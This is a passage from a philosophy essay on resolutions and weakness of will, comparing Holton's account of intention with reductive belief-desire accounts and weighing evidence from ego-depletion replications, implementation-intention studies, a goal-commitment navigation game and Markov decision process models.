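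*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) builds on a view Holton first defended in 1999, that weakness of will is giving up resolutions too readily. More precisely, a weak-willed person unreasonably revises a resolution because of the very desires she made it to defeat. Some such revisions are reasonable. Someone might resolve to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and be desperately thirsty after one. Drinking then wouldn't be weak-willed, and she would only be stubborn to refuse.

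Resolutions challenge the reduction because a person who keeps one seems to act on her intention after the desire behind it has weakened or gone.

### Weakness of will without akrasia

Philosophers have traditionally used "weakness of will" as a name for akrasia, the failing that caused trouble for Davidson's theory. Holton thinks they are different. He describes a man who finds every argument for giving up meat convincing, but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to give it up and never will. This man is akratic, but he isn't weak-willed, since he has no resolution to break.

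Sinhababu's example of Susie shows weakness of will without akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement. Susie has resolved to resist Robert's charm and leave him, but when he pleads with her, she decides that he is worth it even if he steals her money twice a week. She is weak-willed because she gives in to his charm, but she isn't akratic because she now judges that she should stay.

Holton also claimed in 1999 that "weakness of will" ordinarily means breaking resolutions, not akrasia. Alfred Mele tested this by telling students about Joe, a smoker who judges that it would be best to quit on New Year's Eve but never decides to. Eighty per cent agreed that Joe displays some weakness of will. When Mele instead asked whether they agreed that Joe displays no weakness of will, only 58 per cent disagreed. May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, add that some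 students may have thought Joe had resolved to make the decision and had broken that resolution.

They ran their own experiments, in which people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a character displayed weakness of will. In the first, 97 people each read one of four stories. The stories were about a dieter who eats doughnuts, a wife who goes ahead with an affair she planned but thinks wrong, a boy who decided to play football against his better judgement but loses his nerve, and a woman who seduces a colleague without any qualms. The second experiment, with 274 students, used only stories about Carl, who thinks it best not to go skydiving.

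| What the character does | Mean rating, four characters | Mean rating, Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a resolution and acts against his or her judgement | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Acts against his or her judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Breaks a resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

In both experiments, breaking a resolution and acting against one's judgement each significantly raised ratings of weakness of will, and neither had a significantly larger effect than the other. This counts against Holton's claim about ordinary usage, which he gave up. It also counts against Mele's view that either failing is enough, since people were close to neutral, or disagreed, when only one was present. May and Holton conclude that weakness of will is a cluster concept, which people apply more confidently the more of its typical features they find.

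One of these features seems to be that the action is bad. In a third experiment, 117 students judged a case in which Phil abandons an evening's reading to go out with friends. They were more willing to call him weak-willed if the friends were going to pick fights with immigrants than if they were going to watch a film. Whether he had resolved to read French literature or Nazi literature made no significant difference. People's use of "weak-willed" is therefore a poor guide to what resolutions are, though it suggests that they treat breaking a resolution as a failing in its own right.

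### A preference that reverses

Holton connects temptation with the psychiatrist George Ainslie's work on how people discount delayed rewards. If they discount hyperbolically, a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD)

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and a woman can have either a reward of 4 on day 10 or a reward of 8 on day 13.

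| Day | Value of 4 on day 10 | Value of 8 on day 13 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/11 = 0.36 | 8/14 = 0.57 | the later reward |
| 8 | 4/3 = 1.33 | 8/6 = 1.33 | neither |
| 9 | 4/2 = 2 | 8/5 = 1.6 | the earlier reward |
| 10 | 4/1 = 4 | 8/4 = 2 | the earlier reward |

Her preference reverses even though she has learned nothing except that time has passed. If she discounted exponentially, so that each day of delay multiplied a reward's value by the same factor *δ*, the later reward would be worth 2*δ*³ times as much as the earlier one on every day up to day 10, and her preference would not reverse.

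Suppose she resolved on day 0 to wait for the larger reward. What does she intend on day 9? The natural answer is that she still intends to wait, although she now wants the earlier reward more and may well give in tomorrow. (The answer would matter to an AI assistant that she had asked to hold her to her resolution.)

The reductive analyses appear to differ on whether she ever intended to wait. On Ridge's analysis, an intention requires a predominant desire, so on day 8 she stopped intending to wait, without giving it any thought. Sinhababu's analysis depends on what she would do if she believed that the moment to act had come. She would then want the earlier reward more, by 4 to 2. This is true on day 0 as well as day 9, so unless she has some further desire, she never met his conditions for intending to wait.

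### The resolution as a second desire

Holton considers an obvious reply on behalf of people who explain all action by beliefs and desires, which is that someone who keeps a resolution has a further desire to stick to her resolutions. A smoker who wants to quit "soon" can always have one more cigarette first. But if she resolves to quit on Monday and strongly wants to stick to her resolutions, she can't satisfy that desire and also smoke on Monday. The date matters because she chose it, even if her choice was arbitrary.

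In the discounting example, suppose the desire to be resolute has a constant strength *r*. On day 9, waiting is more attractive overall if 1.6 + *r* is greater than 2, so *r* must be more than 0.4. On day 10, *r* must be more than 2. If *r* is 3, she waits. If *r* is 1, she prefers to wait on day 9 but takes the earlier reward on day 10.

With *r* at 1, Ridge can say that on day 9 she intends to wait. Sinhababu's conditions still don't let him say this, since her desires wouldn't make her wait when the moment came. His account then has trouble distinguishing a broken resolution from one that was never made, as it does with the smokers who sincerely say they intend to quit. Sinhababu could say that she has an intention if her desires *would* produce the action at their present strength. This helps on day 9, when her desires favor waiting by 2.6 to 2, but his third condition could then no longer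 depend on what she would do if she believed that day 10 had arrived.

Sinhababu explains how desires about one's own motives can control what one does. An author may want to write a book for the satisfaction of writing it, and not for fame. If this desire is strong enough, it can stop him from writing whenever he thinks fame would be his motive. But such desires don't always succeed. Jane is poor, and an old, kind king has proposed to her. She would like to marry him for his kindness and not his money, but his kindness alone doesn't attract her enough, and wishing it did doesn't change this. On this view, whether a resolution prevails over competing desires similarly depends on its strength, and a person whose resolution fails may feel guilt or shame.

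A reductionist can also add beliefs to the explanation. The smoker might think that if she resists this cigarette she will give up for good, and that if she smokes it she never will. Her desire to quit would then give her a direct reason not to smoke it. Holton replies that the second belief is hard to justify, because many people give up only after several attempts.

### Holding on by not reconsidering

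Holton's main objection is that these accounts misdescribe what keeping a resolution is like. He thinks there would be no struggle if one desire just outweighed another, but people typically have to make an effort. This is weak evidence because, as he admits, choosing from an attractive menu can also take effort when no resolution is involved. He thinks the shame of breaking a resolution is different from regret about a dish one didn't order, but Sinhababu can explain the shame as the result of a defeated desire about one's own conduct.

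He instead follows Bratman in treating intentions as states distinct from beliefs and desires, and holds that they can move people to act without a further desire to carry them out. He thinks people keep resolutions mainly by not reconsidering them. The woman intends on day 9 to wait because she decided to on day 0 and hasn't reconsidered. Even if she wants the earlier reward more, she doesn't need a stronger desire to wait.

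Someone can refuse to reconsider a resolution and still think about it. A person who has just given up smoking has to notice when she reaches for a cigarette, and it may help to remember why she gave up. Holton calls this rehearsal. But to reconsider, she would have to suspend her resolution and be ready to change it. She may be unable to keep the thought of a cigarette out of her mind, but she can avoid working through the case for having one. Similarly, people told not to think of the number two can hardly avoid thinking of it, but they can easily avoid doing a long multiplication.

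Holton later defined a resolution as an intention together with a second intention not to abandon the first in the face of temptation, according to a review of his 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Liberman objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. This objection is serious if the second intention alone must keep people to their resolutions, but less serious if people also have habits of not reconsidering.

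Some of Holton's evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come back and get two. Children waited much less well if they could see either reward, although Mischel had expected that seeing the two cookies would help them wait. Many of the most successful children covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton suggests that the sight of the cookies made children reconsider.

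Sinhababu's theory explains the same result by the effect of vivid images on desire. Suppose that a child's motives are like the woman's on day 10, with a desire to be resolute of strength 3. The desires that favor waiting total 2 + 3 = 5, against 4 for cookies now, so the child waits. If seeing cookies doubles the desires for cookies now and later but leaves the desire to be resolute unchanged, the total for waiting is 4 + 3 = 7, against 8 for cookies now, and the child gives in. This explains why seeing even the larger reward makes waiting harder, and it fits Mischel's finding that the sight interfered less with waiting if the children thought of the cookies as unreal.

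Susie's change of mind fits both theories too. Sinhababu again explains it by vivid images, and adds that she may change her mind back, still without new information, once she and Robert are apart. Holton can agree that her desire made her reconsider, and add that she would have kept her resolution if she hadn't reconsidered. They disagree about whether her ability to refuse would have been just another desire.

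### Does willpower run out?

Holton thinks people refuse to reconsider their resolutions by using willpower, a separate faculty that works like a muscle. His evidence was experiments by Roy Baumeister, Mark Muraven and others on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. In one experiment, people who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolates alone gave up sooner on puzzles afterwards. In another, people who had suppressed their feelings during a film let go of a handgrip sooner. Holton argued that if resolutions differed only in strength, it would be strange for keeping one to weaken so many unrelated ones.

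This evidence looks much weaker now. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, report that their own analysis of published studies found an effect of *d* = 0.62, but that another analysis, which corrected for bias in small studies, found almost none. Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. With a *d* of 0.62, the average person in the depleted group does about as well as someone at the 27th percentile of the other group, compared with the 48th percentile for a *d* of 0.06.

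Several groups of laboratories then agreed on their methods in advance and pooled their results. The first large replication, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, used a task based on crossing out the letter "e". Dang (2016), in a commentary of the same title, objected that the replication had left out part of the original task, in which people formed a habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to break it.

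Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, restored the step of forming a habit. At 20 of their laboratories, everyone formed the habit by crossing out every "e" for seven minutes, and then half had to follow more complicated rules. The researchers measured how long people kept trying to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. At the other 16 laboratories, people wrote a story about a trip, and half had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". Everyone there then estimated things like the number of seeds in a watermelon.

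More recently, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a much more intense first task in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. Inzlicht writes in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that it lasted 30 to 40 minutes, compared with 5 to 10 in most earlier experiments.

| Study | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 replication | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531, of whom they analysed about 2,460 | 0.06 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.14) |
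| Dang and colleagues | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

Vohs and colleagues found that their data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.30. When they included all participants, the effect was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.08. Another replication, in 12 laboratories, found an effect of 0.10.

Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, thinks the 2025 result settles the matter in his favour, and that the failed replications mostly didn't deplete anyone. The 36-laboratory study gives this some support, because the harder tasks made people only slightly more tired (*d* = 0.24). Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, also deny that the study shows depletion doesn't exist. But people who wrote without "a" or "n" found it far more effortful than the others did (*d*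 = 3.09), and then did almost equally well at the estimates (*d* = 0.01). Brief effort, even when intense, seems to have little effect on later self-control. Prolonged effort does seem to affect it, though Inzlicht thinks this is just fatigue.

Fatigue might still help Holton, who also observed that tired or anxious people find it harder to keep many kinds of resolutions. But explaining this doesn't require a separate faculty, because being tired may make effort more unpleasant and so strengthen the desire to stop. Baumeister himself reports that depleted people perform well again if offered a good enough incentive. Holton expected this too, and compared willpower to fitness. How fast someone runs a mile depends on both the state of her body and how much she wants to run it. The comparison is fair, and a reductionist can accept it, because he claims that intentions consist of beliefs and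 desires, not that beliefs and desires alone determine whether people carry them out.

### Keeping a resolution after a change of mind

Temptation often changes what people think is best as well as what they want, as it did with Susie. If she had stayed resolute after deciding that Robert was worth it, she would have acted against her own judgement. Yao (2017) discusses the possibility of being strong-willed in this way in *Strong-willed Akrasia*. It is hard to see how staying resolute against one's own judgement could be rational.

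One answer is Bratman's no-regret condition. If the woman in the discounting example waits, she will have 8 on day 13 and will probably be glad she waited, whereas if she takes the 4, she will probably regret it by then. Sticking to her plan therefore meets the condition. But on day 10 she may ask why her opinion on day 13 should count for more than her present one. Bratman can reply that people who make plans care how they will view those plans at the end. Most people do care, but the reply gives no reason to someone who doesn't, or who expects to be glad only because she is proud of her stubbornness.

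Holton prefers a rule about reconsidering, under which a resolution gives a person a reason not to reopen the question in response to the desires she meant it to defeat. Only unusual circumstances, such as the terrible thirst, override this reason. If she does reopen the question, the resolution becomes just one consideration among many. A young smoker who resolves to quit today could as reasonably have resolved to quit next week, and then she would have had no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette. It would be bootstrapping to say that her resolution makes the cigarette worse. Holton says only that the resolution makes it reasonable for her not to reconsider whether to smoke.

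He compares this to living under a god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for people to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division. In an abstract in his *Bibliography*, Holton extends the idea to judgements about what is best. A resolute person reopens neither the question of what to do nor the question of what is best. Her judgement therefore hasn't shifted, though it would if she thought about it, so she isn't akratic.

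This is a good defence of the woman who waits without reopening the question, but it doesn't help Susie once she has reconsidered. It also applies equally to bad resolutions. Huckleberry Finn resolves to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't go through with it. Holton thinks Huck plausibly shows weakness of will, yet readers are glad he does. A habit of not reconsidering would have made him turn Jim in.

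Alison McIntyre distinguishes being irresolute from being irrational, which this case conflates. *The varying rationality of weakness of the will* (Messerli, Fink and Reuter, 2022) describes her view as being that people who break resolutions always deserve criticism for being irresolute, but that breaking one can still be the rational thing to do if the reasons are strong enough.

Messerli and colleagues also asked 505 people to imagine a temptation, either a pastry during a diet or a favourite film when they had a job application to write. Participants valued each option, said which they would choose, and rated how rational their choice was. Of the 121 who gave in, 54 had placed a higher value on the option they turned down. Acting against their valuation lowered people's rationality ratings, but giving in lowered them much more. The pattern was the same for the film, where the story mentioned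 no resolution. So although the result might suggest that people think it irrational to break a resolution even after a change of mind, they may have been responding to what they thought they ought to do.

Other philosophers doubt that rationality requires people to keep their intentions over time. Sarah Paul argues that there is no such general requirement. Many people have good reason to be steadfast much of the time, but on her view how much this matters is a question for moral philosophy. Sergio Tenenbaum holds that the demands of rationality apply to actions that extend over time, not to separate intentions about the future. On his view, a smoker who is trying to quit need not be making a mistake when she smokes one cigarette, but she goes wrong if she smokes so often that she fails to quit, whether or not she broke a resolution each time.

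This fits smoking well, because no single cigarette decides the matter. It fits the choice between 4 and 8 less well, because the woman makes it only once and can't make up for it later. Paul and Tenenbaum could say that if she takes the 4, her mistake is ending up with less, and that she would have made the same mistake without a resolution. If they are right, a reductionist doesn't have to explain why she *ought* to keep her resolution on day 10, but still has to explain how, on day 9, she can intend to wait for a reward that she no longer wants most.

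## Do experiments separate intention from desire?

If someone can intend to wait for a reward she no longer wants most, the difference between her intention and her desires should show in what she says or does. Psychologists have studied how people use the words "want" and "intend", what happens when an experiment strengthens people's intentions, and how firmly people keep to a goal when another becomes easier to reach. Much of this research is hard to interpret because whatever strengthens an intention usually strengthens a desire as well.

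### When people say "intend"

Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, proposed that people say someone intends something, rather than merely wants it, only if they think it is an action of her own that she reached by reasoning and is committed to. Two groups, of 109 and 206 students, filled in missing verbs in short sentences, choosing from verbs of desire, such as "want" and "hope", and the verbs "intend", "plan" and "decide".

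| Sentence to complete | Chose a verb of intention |
|---|---|
| I am serious: I … *you* to be back by midnight | 6% |
| I am serious: I … to be back by midnight | 82% |
| Beth … to buy high-risk stock, but fears losing money | 30% |
| Beth needs money fast, so she … to buy high-risk stock | 89% |
| She … to move to Europe some day, a childhood dream | 15% |
| She … to move to Europe next year | 41% |
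| She … to move to Europe, and has already given notice | 84% |

Beth's case is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Most students chose "decided" after "so she", perhaps because those words lead readers to expect a report of what she did next. But more students still chose "planned" or "intended" (25 per cent) than a verb of desire (11 per cent).

The first two rows are relevant to whether an operator can intend what her assistant does. In a sample of news articles, verbs of intention were about the person's own conduct 98 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for verbs of desire. An operator would therefore more naturally say that she *wants* her assistant to book a seat than that she *intends* it to. But Ferrero's argument that people can intend such things doesn't depend on how often they say so.

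Malle and Knobe put aside the question of what desires and intentions are. People could apply the two words by different criteria even if an intention is a desire in a certain condition, just as they tell ice from water although ice is frozen water. These sentences also don't describe anyone like Alan, who has decided to resist what he most wants to do. A study of such cases could show whether people go by someone's decision or by her strongest desire when the two conflict. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) come closer to this in *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention*, where people in two experiments expected others with conflicting desires to plan in line with their intentions.

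In *The distinction between desires and intentions*, Perugini and Bagozzi (2004) argued that desire and intention are distinct, although psychologists who study attitudes have often treated the terms as synonyms. On their account, what people intend seems more feasible to them than what they merely desire, closer to action and less remote in time.

Sinhababu's account predicts these differences. Many desires don't meet his conditions for being intentions, so desires in general will seem less feasible and further from action than intentions. To challenge his account, researchers would have to find the same differences between intentions and the desires that do meet his conditions.

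### Changing people's intentions

Many people who intend to exercise don't, and those who do might have exercised anyway. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) tested whether intentions affect behaviour by collecting 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group. In all of them, the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) compare the results with two later meta-analyses, by Rhodes and Dickau on exercise and by McDermott and colleagues on exercise and diet.

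| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Effect on intentions (*d*) | Effect on behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

These are the same units as in the willpower experiments, so a *d* of 0.36 means the average person who got the treatment did better than about 64 per cent of the comparison group. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which the treatment hardly affected intentions (*d* = 0.07) but still changed behaviour, though by less (*d* = 0.20).

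This is good evidence that strengthening an intention changes behaviour, though by less than the intention itself changes. It doesn't show what intentions consist of. A treatment that persuades people that exercise is worth the trouble will make them want to exercise more, and if intentions consist of desires and beliefs, that will itself strengthen their intentions. The questionnaires don't separate intention from desire either, because people typically rate how far they agree with statements like "I intend to exercise five times a week", and someone who is very keen but hasn't decided anything might agree strongly.

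One way to try to separate intention from desire is to trace how a change in attitude affects behaviour. Conner and Norman describe a meta-analysis of 87 treatments that gave people a more favourable attitude to some behaviour (*d* = 0.47). These treatments also strengthened intentions (0.48) and changed behaviour (0.38), but the change in intentions accounted for only part of the change in behaviour. Perhaps liking an activity can lead people to do it without deciding to. But a questionnaire that measured intentions imperfectly would produce the same pattern even if every effect passed through an intention.

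Desires also still matter once people have formed an intention. In *Goal desires moderate intention-behaviour relations*, Prestwich, Perugini and Hurling (2008) tracked fruit eating in a group of 119 people and drinking in groups of 123 and 96. Intentions predicted behaviour more reliably in people who strongly desired the goal that the behaviour served. Prestwich and colleagues conclude that goals and intentions jointly influence action. This is compatible with Bratman's view that desires remain relevant after a decision, since a change of desire can prompt a person to reconsider. A reductionist can explain the result by appealing to two desires, one for good health and one for eating the fruit.

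Bratman makes much of the stability of intentions, but the effect of stability on how well they predict behaviour doesn't set them apart from attitudes. Conner and Norman report that both predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study they review, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions were less stable.

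### If-then plans

A better experiment would take people who want the same thing and give only some of them a plan. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's work on "implementation intentions" comes close to this. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast these with goal intentions, which specify only an end. They express a goal intention using the word "want", as in "I want to achieve goal X!" An implementation intention adds when, where and how the person will act. The operator might tell herself, "If my alarm rings at six, then I will get straight out of bed." The alarm is supposed to start the action without her having to think about it.

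Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies, with over 8,000 participants, which found that if-then plans, or implementation intentions, had an effect of *d* = 0.65. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and found an average effect of 0.36, or 0.27 for changes in behaviour alone. One correction for publication bias left the overall figure at 0.35, and another cut it to 0.15. A newer meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found a small-to-medium effect in 42 studies with 12,957 participants. If-then plans probably help, though less than the early studies suggested.

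Suppose two women want equally to catch the morning train, and the one with an if-then plan is more likely to get up. Then something besides the strength of that desire affects what people do. But Sinhababu never claimed that only strength matters. His conditions include a situation, a behaviour that would help, and a readiness to begin the behaviour in that situation without further reasoning, and an if-then plan has practically the same elements.

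He has to explain how the plan changed anything, since the operator may have known all along that getting up at six would help, in which case her belief is the same as before. The plan adds a link between the alarm and getting up, which looks like the "combining" of desire and belief that King thought he hadn't explained. Some of the benefit may also come from better memory. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Psychology of Planning* (2025) includes prospective memory, or remembering to do things later, among the abilities that if-then planning can improve. Both sides in the dispute can accept that people sometimes forget what they intended.

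### Steering towards one of two equal goals

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, designed a computer game to contrast intention with desire directly. Players steered a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The instructions never mentioned intention or commitment. The researchers also ran the tasks with a simulated player that chose its moves to maximise expected utility, with some random error. Its utility depended only on reaching a restaurant efficiently.

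They report three signs of commitment in people that the simulated player lacked. The first, *goal perseverance*, is carrying on towards a goal after an accident has made it the worse option. The 50 players knew that a random drift might knock them off course at any step, but on the tenth and last round the drift was planned. If a player was eight steps from each restaurant and moved towards the left one, the game pushed her the opposite way, leaving her nine steps from the left restaurant and seven from the right.

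Changing course would have saved two steps, but 35 of the 50 players kept going to the restaurant they had first headed for. The simulated player never kept to its first restaurant in 50 runs. In another experiment, with 20 players, a push left the player equally far from both restaurants. Nineteen players kept to the original one, compared with 11 of 20 simulated runs.

The second sign, *self-binding*, is giving up options for no obvious gain. Barriers created a crossroads with two equally long paths, one leading to a single restaurant and the other keeping both within reach. When the crossroads came four steps into the journey, players took the path to a single restaurant 86 per cent of the time. The simulated player showed no preference between the paths.

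Cheng and colleagues repeated this online with 31 new players, and had another 30 play on the same maps with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths left both restaurants within reach.

| Crossroads | One path leads to a single restaurant | Both paths lead to both restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 34% take that path | 45% take the same path |
| After four steps | 64% take that path | 48% take the same path |

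The figures in the last column don't differ significantly from 50 per cent, so players weren't just responding to the shape of the barriers. They preferred to keep their options open when they met the crossroads immediately, but to close one off when they reached it after a few steps.

The third sign, *temporal leap*, is committing to a later goal before reaching the present one. Twenty players ate dots in a game like Pac-Man. The screen always showed two dots, because a new one appeared whenever a player ate one. When the old and new dots were equally far away, players went for the old one about 57 per cent of the time, and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner than towards a new one. When one dot was five steps further away, they chose it 17 per cent of the time if it was old and only 4 per cent if it was new. The simulated player again showed no bias towards the old dot. This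 effect is much smaller than the other two, and players mostly went for the closer dot.

### Are these desires after all?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a distinct mental state beyond desire. Their results refute a model in which people want only to reach a restaurant quickly and can calculate how to do so without effort, but no reductionist is committed to that model. Sinhababu thinks that what a person attends to can change the strength of her desires, so a player who has been looking at the left restaurant may want to reach it more. The game also contains less conflict than its description suggests, since nobody wants to eat at a restaurant on a screen. Players presumably want to finish the round, and they can do that equally well by reaching either restaurant.

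Changing course also takes some mental effort, and a player may reasonably think that two steps aren't worth that effort. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because planning a route across an empty grid is easy. They cite a 2022 study by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children aged four to six chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Most tended to stick to their choice even when it later turned out to be the harder one, although there was almost nothing to work out. But someone who has decided to help the hungry kitten may well have started to care about it more, which would be a new desire.

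The evidence about children also doesn't fit well with the idea that people persist to save effort. *The development of commitment* (2023) later studied the same kind of commitment in children. In Cheng and colleagues' summary, six-year-olds kept to their goals much as adults did but five-year-olds didn't, and commitment was related to children's executive control. If people persisted only because changing course was too much trouble, we would expect the children with the least executive control to persist most.

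Perhaps players wanted to do what they thought the researchers hoped to see. This seems unlikely to explain the first experiment, since players were asked to take the shortest route and persisting made the route longer. None of them suspected that the last push was deliberate. But they all got the same bonus however well they played, so wasting two steps didn't reduce their pay. The online players were paid for efficiency, but they were tested for self-binding, which didn't lengthen anyone's route.

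A desire to look consistent is harder to rule out. A companion study, *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues), found that people persevered more when someone was watching or when another player was using the same map. *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues) suggests that people who act alone still have an imagined audience. If so, they may keep to a goal because they want to make sense to that audience. This would explain where commitment comes from, but it would do so by adding a desire.

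Sinhababu could also appeal to a desire to finish what one has begun. That would explain perseverance well, but not self-binding, because a player set on the left restaurant can reach it just as quickly by the path that keeps both within reach. For the same reason, self-binding doesn't follow from Bratman's theory either. Cheng and colleagues point out that a player who picked a goal at random and stuck to it wouldn't put the other one out of reach. Players may just dislike having to keep thinking about two goals. Cheng and colleagues rightly object that comparing the paths also takes thought, but a player might see at a glance that one path leads away from the other restaurant.

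Another explanation of persistence is how the brain controls action. According to the blog post *the will*, attending to one thing suppresses its competitors, and an active motor plan suppresses rival movements. An intention that someone is acting on will therefore tend to sustain itself. This could explain persistence over the few seconds of a game, but it is less helpful for explaining the operator, who picks a train on Sunday and doesn't think about it again until Tuesday. A reductionist can also say that desires sustain themselves in the same way.

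### Experiments that could decide more

A useful change to the game would separate *picking* a restaurant from merely heading towards it. Half the players would steer as before. For the rest, the computer would make the first few moves towards one restaurant and hand over control just before the push. If both groups kept going equally often, progress, attention or the trouble of changing course would be enough to explain perseverance without the players' own decisions. If only the players who had picked the restaurant kept going, those explanations would fail.

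The researchers could also stop the game after the push and ask players which restaurant they would now like to go to. If picking the left restaurant had made them want it more, many should still choose it, and perhaps even give up part of their bonus to get there. If they had kept going only because they treated the question as closed, most should choose the nearer one when asked again. The second result would count against the view that picking an option creates a new desire for it, but not against Ridge's view that people with intentions desire not to deliberate further.

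To test Ridge's view, researchers would need to measure how much each player minds reconsidering and how much she cares about being consistent, without relying on whether she perseveres. They could then offer small rewards for reconsidering. If perseverance rose and fell with these desires, and disappeared in players who had neither, there would be little left for a separate state of intention to explain. If players with neither desire still kept to the restaurant they had picked, and did so more than players whom the computer had steered there, reductionists would have to find another desire that explains it and show that the players have it.

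## Does expected-utility theory have room for intentions?

After the push in the restaurant game, most people kept going to the restaurant they had first headed for. Cheng and colleagues compared them with a simulated player that maximised expected utility, which turned round every time. Its calculations included no record of where it had been heading. Decision theorists could add such a record, but it is less clear whether this would make an intention a kind of preference.

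### Why past decisions drop out

The simulated player was solving a Markov decision process, the standard model of a choice that takes several steps. The model has five parts:

- a set of states *s*, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions *a*
- the probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- the utility R(*s*, *a*) of taking that action in that state, usually called the reward
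- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's task as choosing the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards. The value V(*s*) of a state is the most the agent can expect from there on, and it satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

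V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′) ]

The sum covers every possible next state *s*′. A state's value is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows it.

The right-hand side depends on the present state and what may follow, but not on how the agent got there. So an action that is best in a state is best whatever the agent did or decided earlier. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) gives the standard result that at least one optimal policy assigns each state a single action, based on that state alone.

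The past can still matter through the state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that the state has to include any information the agent uses to decide what to do. If the operator bought a ticket yesterday, the ticket is part of today's state because it changes what today's actions will cost her. If she only made a decision yesterday, the trains and fares haven't changed, so a description of her situation that lists only trains and fares will leave the decision out.

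### A push in the wrong direction

Suppose two goals, each worth 10, are 8 steps apart on a line, and each step subtracts 1 from the agent's total. The agent starts midway between them, and there is no discounting (*γ* = 1). It takes one step to the left, and then an unexpected push moves it two steps to the right. The table gives each goal's value to the agent from then on, ignoring the steps already taken.

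| Position | Left goal | Right goal | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 4 steps from each | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Either |
| After one step left | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Left |
| After the push | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Right |

The Bellman equation gives the same answer one step at a time. After the push, a step to the left leads back to the midpoint, which is worth 6, or 5 after subtracting 1 for the step. A step to the right leads to a position worth 8, or 7 after the same subtraction. A maximiser turns round, while an agent committed to the left goal carries on and ends up with 2 less.

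If the trouble of changing plans reduces utility by *c*, turning round is worth 7 − *c*, so commitment is better only if *c* is more than 2. The trouble might be working out a new route or telling a friend to wait somewhere else.

Finding out whether to change goals also takes effort. If one push in ten makes the other goal better by 2, checking after every push gains an average of 0.2, so it isn't worthwhile if the effort of each check outweighs that gain. (In Cheng and colleagues' game, only about one random drift in ten left the original restaurant no better than the other.) If the agent treats checking as one more action and uses the equation to decide when to check, it must also decide whether that calculation is worth doing, and so on. The statistician Leonard Savage, whom van Hees and Roy (2007) quote in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, suspected that any formal attempt to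 solve this problem would lead to a "fruitless and endless regression".

### Storing the goal

The most obvious way to add an intention is to make the agent's current goal part of the state. There are then two states in which the agent is 5 steps from the left goal, one with "left" stored and one with "right" stored, and a policy can give a different action for each. Murphy's general model of an agent already includes a stored goal, and the agent computes its rewards by comparing its situation with that goal. If "left" is stored and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the stored goal, it keeps going left after the push, because reaching the right goal would bring no reward.

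But a stored goal affects what the agent does only if the rewards depend on it, replacing it carries a penalty, or something keeps the agent from reconsidering. Otherwise, if the agent still values both goals at 10, its best move after the push is to replace "left" with "right" and turn round.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent's intentions as the possible desires, goals, norms and tasks that it is committed to. Each commitment has a priority, conditions under which it persists or ends, and a range of permitted behaviour. It can also lie dormant, as the operator's plan to catch a train does while she has lunch on Monday. A reductionist should like the idea that intentions are selected from desires and the like. But the definition also relies heavily on the conditions for keeping and dropping a commitment, which are not desires.

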